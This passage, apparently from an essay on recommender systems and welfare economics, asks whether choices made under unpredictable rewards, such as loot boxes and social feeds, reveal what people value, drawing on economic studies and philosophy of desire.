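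The platform can also learn from ratings collected at the end of a session. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when p is greater than q and posts are worth less than twice W, average welfare falls as sessions get longer. If ratings first rise with session length and then fall, the platform can infer that its posts are valuable but hard to stop reading. These tests would detect any impulsive use, even of a regular feed, so the platform would have to repeat them under different schedules to measure how much unpredictability contributes to it.

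### What random prizes can reveal

Some video games offer loot boxes, which are virtual packages that contain a random item. Players face an explicit lottery, and the company records every result. In *What Makes Players Pay?*, Amano and Simonov (2024) studied 2.52 million players of a free Japanese puzzle game to learn whether people open loot boxes because the items help them win or because they enjoy opening the boxes.

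The game had 173 stages, and players chose up to four characters to help them in each one. Rare characters were stronger, and the main way to get them quickly was to open boxes. Players could pay for the boxes with coins earned in the game or bought with real money. The 1.5 percent of players whom the industry calls "whales" accounted for 90 percent of the real money spent.

Because the boxes' contents were random, it was possible to measure how useful the boxes were. Suppose two players at the same stage with equally good characters each opened a box, and only one got a rare character. If players opened boxes to win stages, the lucky player should go back to the puzzles and the unlucky one should be more likely to open another box. Ordinary players behaved this way. Among those whose characters were still weak, a one-point increase in the total rarity of their best four characters lowered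 the chance that they would open another box next by 8.8 percentage points. The drop was only 3.1 points for high spenders, and high spenders who already had strong characters showed no detectable response.

Amano and Simonov then fitted a model in which players look ahead and decide whether to play a stage, open one box, open eleven boxes or leave for good. The model distinguishes the functional value of a box, which is what its contents add to future play, from direct utility, which is whatever else makes players open boxes. To separate the two, they calculated what being able to open boxes was worth to players, then repeated the calculation with the improvement in players' characters removed.

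Functional value accounts for nearly 90 percent of the total for ordinary players, while direct utility accounts for 97 percent for high spenders. This is good evidence that people can open the same box for different reasons, and that a learner shouldn't interpret everyone's choices the same way.

But the averages partly reflect how far players got in the game. Half of all players never got past stage 4, and new characters help most at the beginning. At stage 50, direct utility accounts for 93 percent of the value for ordinary players and 96 percent for high spenders. At the start, players had to open one or two boxes to raise their chance of winning a stage by one percentage point. Near the end they had to open 50 or 60, yet they opened boxes about as often. Both ordinary players and high spenders seem to keep wanting to open boxes after the boxes have stopped being useful.

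### What is in direct utility?

In this model, "direct utility" is what remains after subtracting usefulness, and it isn't necessarily enjoyment. It may be the thrill of finding out what is in the box, which would be a real benefit, or a compulsion to open another one. Amano and Simonov say that their data can't separate the thrill from self-control problems and addiction, and warn readers not to treat their estimates as measures of welfare.

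About a third of the direct utility of high spenders comes from state dependence, which here means that players are more likely to open a box if they have just opened one. In a simulation without it, revenue fell by 91 percent. Compulsion could produce this pattern, but so could enjoying opening several boxes in a row or being in the mood to open them that day. Amano and Simonov accept that the estimate may mix true momentum with lasting differences in taste.

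How an analyst interprets direct utility can reverse the meaning of a result. In another simulation, a lifetime spending cap of $500 let high spenders keep 99.9 percent of the value they got from opening boxes, and the company kept 85 percent of its revenue from them. If direct utility is enjoyment, the players lose almost nothing, but if it is compulsion, the calculation counts harm as a benefit and shows the cap preserving nearly all of it. In *Discussion*, a response to the study, Ibnat (2024), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asks whether the revenue lost under the cap comes from costs that high spenders impose on themselves without taking them into account. The model can't be used to answer this, because it infers the value of a box from the decision to open it.

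Mistaken beliefs could also inflate the estimate of direct utility. In an experiment reported in *What Drives Demand for Loot Boxes?*, Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024) found that two common design features, hiding the odds and showing people a flattering selection of results, together doubled what people would pay for a lottery on average. Both made people overestimate their chance of winning. The Japanese game displayed its odds before each purchase, which should have reduced this error, but players may not have believed them. If high spenders expected more rare characters than they got, the model would count some of their misplaced hope as a taste for opening boxes.

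In what looks like a direct test of variable reward, Amano and Simonov simulated boxes with the same average rarity but more or less variable contents. Revenue fell by at most 6 percent and rose by at most 30 percent, with the largest rise when they halved the variability. By comparison, making the stages ten percentage points harder to win more than doubled revenue. If uncertainty were what attracted high spenders, we might expect them to lose interest as the boxes became more predictable.

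But the simulation holds direct utility constant, so players get the same thrill from a box whose contents hardly vary as from one that might contain almost anything. Only the usefulness of the contents changes, and high spenders care little about that. Amano and Simonov acknowledge that they can't account for changes in direct utility when the randomness changes. The small effect is therefore evidence about the usefulness of variable prizes, and it leaves open how much variability affects how strongly people want to open the box.

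### What the model would need

The loot-box study had an excellent record of what each player received, but it did not experimentally vary the odds. Players won different prizes by chance from similar lotteries, which showed how they respond to luck. To learn how they respond to uncertainty, the researchers would have needed to give similar players different lotteries.

For the woman's feed, the log should record when each message or post arrived, when she could first have seen it, and whether a badge was visible. Empty checks matter as much as successful ones. The order of posts matters too, because a daily average can be the same whether one post in every ten is good or ten good posts come in a row.

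The platform should also vary the schedule at random, to separate the schedule's effect from the effect of users' tastes. Existing differences in schedule aren't enough, because a recommender responds to the people who use it. A user's love of short comedy videos may lead her to check more often and also change the mixture of posts she receives. An analyst could then mistake her enthusiasm for an effect of the mixture.

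Choices alone can't separate enjoyment from the schedule effect, so the last requirement is at least one measure of welfare from outside the choices being explained, such as ratings at random moments or plans made the day before. Ratings would help in the earlier example of the woman who makes 30 checks on the regular feed and 40 on the unpredictable one, where the apparent value of a check rises by 0.98. Suppose her average rating of the time she spends checking also rises, by half a point.

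The analyst needs to know what half a rating point is worth on the utility scale. A separate test could improve the posts while keeping the schedule regular. If the value implied by her choices then rises by 0.6 for each extra rating point, half a point is worth 0.3. Enjoyment explains 0.3 of the 0.98 rise, and the schedule effect is the other 0.68. The corrected value of a check on the unpredictable feed is 0.41 + 0.3 = 0.71, about half of the 1.39 that the noisy-choice rule gives.

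If the change in ratings has a standard error of 0.16 points, as in the earlier example with 200 ratings under each schedule, the corrected value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. This range excludes any error in the exchange rate of 0.6. It also relies on her choices on the regular feed reflecting her welfare, although even a predictable feed can tempt people to stay too long.

The ratings could also help an analyst choose between models. The woman who checks at 30 of her 50 moments on the unpredictable feed is slightly better off for each check if the schedule multiplies the pull of checking, and much worse off if the schedule puts her in a hot mode at half of the 50 moments. The analyst can't tell which model is right from how often she checks, but could look for the difference by comparing her ratings with and without the phone in her hand.

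## Does discounting override what people value?

In the last example, the analyst cut the value of a check from 1.39 to 0.71 without consulting the woman with the phone. She could object that the chance of finding something may be why she looks, or that she got what she wanted, since she wanted to check and did. She could also object that no one has shown she has a truer preference than the one she acted on, and that anyone who decides which of her choices count gains some power over her. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

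### Suspense and hope

People sometimes seek out uncertainty. Anglers fish for trout they could buy, sports fans avoid hearing the score before they watch a recorded match, and a scientist might be a little sorry to find the answer to her question in an old journal. An analyst who subtracts the effect of uncertainty on such people's choices may leave out what they enjoy most.

In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) model this idea by assuming that people get "entertainment utility" from changes in their beliefs. Suspense increases with the variance of a person's next belief, and surprise increases with how far her belief has just moved. When someone plays a slot machine that pays with probability p, her belief that this play will win is about to jump from p to either 1 or 0. The variance is p(1 − p), the same formula Linnet used to measure gamblers' uncertainty. If the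 machine pays on 9 percent of plays, each play has about 0.08 units of suspense. A cup final between equal teams has 0.25 units over the whole match, because the variances of all the small changes in belief add up, on average, to p(1 − p), and p is 0.5.

Someone who plays a slot machine ten times a minute therefore gets about 49 units an hour. The measure covers only how far beliefs move, so slot machines score very high as entertainment, even though a fan cares far more about the final than a player does about one spin. An analyst has to add weights for how much people care, and inferring those weights from how long people play would assume that playing shows enjoyment.

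Research on viewers has the same difficulty. Simonov, Ursu and Zheng, in *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, use detailed viewing records from Twitch, where people watch others play video games, to estimate how much suspense and surprise matter to the audience. Such records can show whether suspense keeps people watching, but not whether they enjoy it, because an urge to see what happens next would also keep them watching.

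Anticipation is a separate benefit, which economists model as utility from looking forward to a reward. Someone who buys a raffle ticket on Monday for a draw on Saturday can enjoy five days of hope. A refresh takes about a second, which leaves little time for anticipation, although the woman may look forward to her next check in the hours before it.

The suspense measure can help test her complaint. Suppose again that messages from friends arrive at random, about one an hour. Forty-two minutes after her last check, there is a 50 percent chance that one is waiting, so the next check has 0.25 units of suspense. One minute after her last check, the chance is 1.7 percent and the suspense is only 0.016. Making 29 evenly spaced checks over the ten minutes after her last check would give her less suspense in total (0.17) than a single check after 42 minutes. Someone who checks that often probably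 isn't doing it for the suspense.

If she does enjoy the suspense, that enjoyment is part of e, the experienced value of a check, and should not be discounted. Her complaint is therefore a good reason to measure enjoyment before discounting anything, but it doesn't show that the schedule effect is zero.

### Getting what one wants

She might reply that enjoyment is not what matters. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes the view that getting what she wants is good in itself for a person, and not getting it is bad in itself. Most philosophers who hold this view add that a stronger desire makes fulfilment better and frustration worse. If they are right, a schedule that strengthens her desire to check also makes each check do her more good. The learner's estimate of e + s would then be correct and need no discounting.

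Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the desire theory of welfare even for "artificially aroused" desires, so on his account it doesn't matter whether the app planted the woman's desire to check it. He argues that each kind of supposedly defective desire either isn't defective or is defective in a way the theory can explain. For example, a check at 2 a.m. can be bad for the woman because it frustrates her desire to sleep.

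What she desires does matter. Suppose her desire for a good post has strength 1 each time she checks, and she finds one on a tenth of her checks. If a fulfilled desire counts as a gain and a frustrated one as an equal loss, ten checks give her a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If unpredictability doubles the strength of the desire, the total becomes −16. But if she only wants to look, every check fulfils her desire, and doubling its strength raises her total from 10 to 20. So even an analyst who accepts the theory can't assume that a stronger desire is good for her.

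The theory also needs an account of which desires count. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take. The person wakes every morning with a strong desire for another injection and has ample supplies, so he satisfies a strong desire every day. It seems absurd that this makes him better off. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing it.

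Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, answers these cases by separating two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she desires only what genuinely attracts her, meaning that she finds it appealing and views it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. The radio man has none, and on the most natural reading neither does Parfit's addict, so satisfying their urges does them no good.

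The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, so it is close to decision utility. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that choices necessarily follow behavioural preferences, while welfare follows genuine ones, and that the two diverge every day, as when people go to the dentist without any enthusiasm. This divergence makes it hard to infer welfare from the log. Asking people what attracts them is a better method, but Fanciullo warns that they often misjudge their own feelings.

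"Wanting" can be a purely behavioural pull or a genuine attraction. When cocaine users press a button for a dose too low to feel, and call it worthless, the pull seems purely behavioural. But Heathwood counts a smoker's longing for cigarettes during a month of quitting as genuine attraction, which makes it a bad month for him even though he gets what he chose. Heathwood also quotes David Hume's remark that uncertainty increases the passions. If unpredictable rewards make the feed more appealing to the woman, and don't just make her check it more often, part of the schedule effect may count towards her welfare even if her mood doesn't improve. An analyst could look for this by asking how keen she was to check, as well as how she felt while checking.

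### Whose preference is the true one?

In the first example with a change of schedule, the value of a check inferred from the woman's choices was −1.39 under the regular schedule and +1.39 under the variable one. Calling the first figure her true preference and the second a distortion of it relies on a kind of reasoning that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that people who reason this way imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that a faulty psychological shell stops the person from acting on. Behavioural economists describe the shell's faults in detail but don't explain how the inner agent thinks.

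Infante and colleagues use an experiment with coffee mugs to show the difficulty. Students who owned a mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

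Better reasoning might not remove such differences. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect self-control, a vast memory and all published information, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man. Joe is more likely to take a cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the cake, but its position may still draw his attention to how good it would taste. Similarly, someone who knew the exact odds of finding a new message might still be more inclined to look when she couldn't tell whether one was there.

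Her two sets of choices may be consistent. The order in which posts arrive is part of what a feed provides, just as not knowing the murderer is part of what a detective novel provides, whereas a cake is the same wherever it is placed. She could dislike checking a regular feed and like checking an unpredictable one without making a mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistaken. When energy companies sell identical gas and electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to find the cheapest. An analyst can safely assume they would rather pay less. If the woman thinks 40 percent of her checks will turn up something good, and only 20 percent do, she has also made a clear mistake. If she knows the odds and checks anyway, the analyst has no similar standard for calling her choice a mistake.

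Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks economists can still judge which options are better for a person by that person's own standards. Thoma starts from a dilemma about "true" preferences. If they are real mental states, it is implausible that everyone has a complete and consistent set of them. If they are what a person would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she cares about now. For example, someone who already knew everything would have no wish to learn, but that doesn't make learning worthless to someone who doesn't know everything.

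Thoma's solution is to base welfare on "direct desires", the attitudes a person has towards features of her options, such as hearing from friends or being well rested. The person combines these into an overall preference only when she has to choose. Following Bernheim, Thoma counts a choice as a mistake only if a misunderstanding changed it. If a person's choices conflict and she hasn't misunderstood anything, her desires may be too vague to rank the options. An analyst should then leave the ranking open rather than invent a precise preference for her.

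By this standard, an analyst can correct for the woman's mistaken odds but not for every extra check. If she understands both schedules and treats them as two settings for the same choice, it is indeterminate whether checking is better for her than leaving the phone alone. The exception would be a pull that, like the radio man's urge, reflects none of her direct desires and so isn't a way of weighing what she cares about. But an analyst would need evidence of such a pull other than the number of checks.

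Other philosophers and economists still disagree about whether purified preferences make sense. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends them without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, whatever process produced them. But coherence alone wouldn't show which of two conflicting valuations to keep. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result in which an analyst cannot both treat the context of a choice as irrelevant to welfare and defer to the consumer.

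Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead of ranking options. By this standard, a platform that added a regular feed beside its unpredictable one would improve matters, whichever one its users chose. Fanciullo objects that a policy that left everyone asleep for life could then do as well as one that made them happy, provided they had the same opportunities. That is a good reason not to equate opportunity with welfare, but a platform that can't tell which schedule suits someone still has few better options than offering both.

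### A scientist and a slot player

A rule that discounts every choice made under uncertain reward would discount a scientist's choices as much as a slot player's if 9 percent of the experiments gave a useful result and the machine paid on 9 percent of plays. Both people carry on through long runs of failure and stay later than they meant to. The rule would also discount applying for jobs, writing novels and asking people out, but it would count filling a café stamp card, which has a predictable reward, among the best evidence of what anyone values.

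One difference is that a scientist can use a failed experiment to rule out an explanation, while a slot player learns nothing about the next spin from a losing one. Another is that uncertainty is essential to gambling in a way that it isn't to much of science. A scientist who hopes to cure a disease would be delighted if someone handed her the cure, but a slot player who loses $40 on an average evening would not pay $40 to skip the evening. Uncertainty is also essential to a detective novel, so this doesn't show that the player is any worse off for playing.

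The rule also fails for a statistical reason. Suppose the reward schedule, rather than anything they value, explains the extra use of 30 percent of a feed's heavy users. Everyone on the feed faces the same uncertainty, so learning that a particular heavy user faces it leaves the probability that the schedule explains her extra use at 30 percent. If the figure were 10 percent on a feed with predictable rewards, the analyst would have a reason to examine the unpredictable feed more closely, but would still be wrong about most of its heavy users if they treated everyone's choices as distorted.

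Regret might help identify cases where discounting overrides what people value, but most plays on a slot machine lose, so a player can regret the result without regretting the decision. A scientist whose project fails after ten years may feel the same. The evidence is stronger if people regret playing even on evenings when they won, or if they wouldn't choose another such evening without knowing how it would end.

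Advance choices against an activity are stronger evidence, and most participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did set limits that restricted their use. But people usually plan to do less of something, not to give it up. If a scientist promises her family that she will leave the laboratory by seven and stays until nine, there is reason to doubt that she values the last two hours, but not that she values her career. Similarly, if a woman plans to check her phone 30 times and checks it 40 times, a learner has reason to doubt only the value of the extra ten checks.

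Lack of enjoyment is harder to interpret, because people also do dull things for the result, as scientists do with much laboratory work. A low enjoyment rating is stronger evidence if the woman can't name another reason for checking, as someone waiting for news of a sick friend could.

These signs are more useful together. Suppose that 60 percent of users whose choices are distorted plan to use the feed less, compared with 20 percent of other users. If a user has such a plan, the odds that her choices are distorted rise from 3:7 (30 percent) to 9:7 (56 percent). Suppose also that 70 percent of the distorted group and 35 percent of the others report little enjoyment and no other purpose for using the feed. If she reports both, the odds double to 18:7 (72 percent).

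In the earlier example of two apps, the regular app became the better bet only when the probability of distortion exceeded about 69 percent. With these invented figures, neither sign alone would be enough to reach that threshold, and both together would barely pass it, at 72 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two signs as independent, but people who don't enjoy something are more likely to plan to do less of it.

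### Someone who endorses the pull

Suppose the woman has seen her log and knows the odds. She gives most of her checks a low rating, and nobody is ill. She says she likes being someone who is always looking out for news, and that she wouldn't weaken the pull to check if she could.

Camerer suggests asking whether people wish they didn't have a desire. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder show that they do by taking medicine that reduces their urge to wash their hands or check the stove. The woman has no such wish, so an analyst can't claim to be helping her get rid of an unwanted desire.

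Approving of a pull is different from being attracted by what it leads to. Heathwood considers a version of Parfit's addict who finds the drug appealing each morning, and argues that he benefits from taking it even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Since the imagined drug has no side effects and never runs out, Heathwood compares it to a new hobby that someone comes to love. The woman, by contrast, might approve of her habit even though few of the checks appeal to her.

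Another of Heathwood's examples fits the woman better. Two friends both want the last slice of pizza. One lets the other have it because that seems the decent thing to do, and never regrets it. She did what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, but was still slightly worse off. No one would conclude that somebody should have made her eat the pizza. The woman's checks might likewise do her little good and still express what she values. Even if a learner correctly recorded that they benefit her little, a platform would be wrong to use that record to overrule her.

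The schedule could have shaped her approval as well as her behaviour. An analyst could test this by asking her again on holiday, after a week without the app. If she gives the same answer and the analyst still blames the schedule, the analyst may be assuming a distortion that nothing could remove, which Bernheim warns against.

### Doubting a choice and restricting it

Infante and colleagues separate the measurement of welfare from the question of what governments should do about it. They note that the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purified preferences as a measurement tool but has serious reservations about using them to steer people. They also point out that calling a choice a mistake makes an intervention easier to accept, because the planner then seems only to be helping an adult, not overruling them the way a parent overrules a two-year-old by limiting their chocolate.

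This separation is harder for a recommender to maintain because it has to put something at the top of the feed. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's cafeteria example, the director must put the cake somewhere, and every position affects what people take. A platform that refuses to discount isn't neutral, because counting every check in full is also a decision about whose choices matter and how much. But having to choose what to put first doesn't entitle the platform to remove options.

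According to Camerer, paternalism could be justified if "wanting" leads people to make choices they don't later like, and if an intervention leaves them liking the results more than they would have on their own or with help they could buy. The intervention should also do little harm to people whose wanting and liking already agree, which rules out many interventions. Of the two women with identical logs in an earlier example, one was better off with the unpredictable app by 1.39 and the other was worse off by 0.81. Blocking the app would harm the first woman more than it helped the second. An optional limit could give the second woman her 0.81 without harming the first.

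The condition also relies on someone to judge what people will like, and that person may have other interests. Camerer mentions bans on advertising the price of glasses, which can profit sellers even though they are presented as protecting buyers. A platform with the power to discount choices could decide that visits to a rival's app were compulsive and visits to its own were sincere. Even Thoma, whose method corrects only people's mistakes about how to reach their own ends, is unsure why we should correct those mistakes if we defer to people when they are wrong about what is good for them.

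The possible responses to a suspect choice differ in how much they take out of the person's hands:

| Response | What it could mean for the woman's feed | Cost to her if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | An occasional question about whether she wants fewer interruptions | A few seconds |
| Offering controls | A daily limit, or a setting that delivers everything at noon and six | None if she ignores them |
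| Ceasing to amplify | The learner no longer makes the feed less predictable because she checks it more | Some suspense she would have liked |
| Blocking | The app won't open after thirty checks | Checks that she valued |

Camerer's proposals fall at different points on this scale. "Dramatizing", or reminding people at the moment of choice how they will feel later, is only a little more intrusive than asking. The feed could show her how many of yesterday's checks found nothing. This may achieve little, since the sports bettors studied by Brown and colleagues already knew their past results, and Camerer notes that programmes meant to frighten teenagers away from crime don't work well. "Licensing", or requiring people to pass a test before using something, is a form of blocking for anyone who fails.

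Ceasing to amplify is unusual because the woman may never notice it. It removes none of her posts and lets her check as often as she likes, so it needs much less evidence than blocking. But it changes what she sees without her agreement, so the platform should tell her and let her reverse it. This would also limit the platform's power to set the discount for its own benefit.

### Can users do the correcting?

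A platform could avoid most of these problems by leaving users to correct their own feeds. If the woman dislikes what her feed has become, she can skip posts until the algorithm learns. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much effort this takes when the algorithm maximises engagement.

As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a reflective system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive system 1 determines for how long. Items are either tempting or rewarding. Tempting items keep everyone engaged for longer, but the woman gets more out of rewarding ones. Some users prefer the tempting items, so the algorithm has to infer from her behaviour which type of user she is. If enough users are like her, she can steer the algorithm easily. If the others outweigh them, it shows her tempting items until she refuses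 one.

Suppose that a tempting item is worth 9 to her and a rewarding one 10. She multiplies the value of each later item by another factor of γ, a number below 1. If she always accepts tempting items, their total value to her is 9/(1 − γ). If she refuses the first, she gets nothing now and rewarding items from then on, worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many items ahead she takes into account. It must be longer than

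r(rewarding) / (r(rewarding) − r(tempting))

where r is the value of an item to her. Here that is 10/(10 − 9), or ten items. If tempting items were worth only 5, she would need to look just two items ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she wants, and someone who doesn't look far enough ahead will go on accepting it indefinitely.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if using it is a slight nuisance. Suppose that pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5 and that tempting items keep her watching twice as long as rewarding ones. The horizon she needs then falls from ten items to six, because she can press the button to tell the algorithm what she wants and still watch some of the tempting items in the meantime.

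Shirali assumes that users already know how much each kind of item is worth to them, which is doubtful under variable reward. If a few memorable posts lead the woman to value tempting items at 9.8 instead of 9, the horizon she needs without the button rises from 10 items to 50. If she values them at more than 10, she won't try to steer at all. In the model, system 2 also has full control over whether to engage, but someone who reaches for her phone before thinking about it has less control.

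She also has no way to refuse a reward schedule. If she skips a dull video, the algorithm may treat that as dislike of similar videos. To object to the unpredictability itself, she would have to skip the good posts too, and the algorithm would probably treat that as a loss of interest in her friends. A timing control would solve this, such as a setting that delivers everything at noon and six. She could turn it on once, in the evening with the feed closed, and people who enjoy the surprise could leave it off.

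Camerer's condition compares an intervention with what people could achieve without it, so the case for doing more than asking is weaker wherever such a setting exists. But companies may be slow to provide one. Camerer expects firms to compete both to exploit people's limited willpower and to sell them protection from it, and a platform that earns money from engagement has an obvious reason to prefer exploitation.
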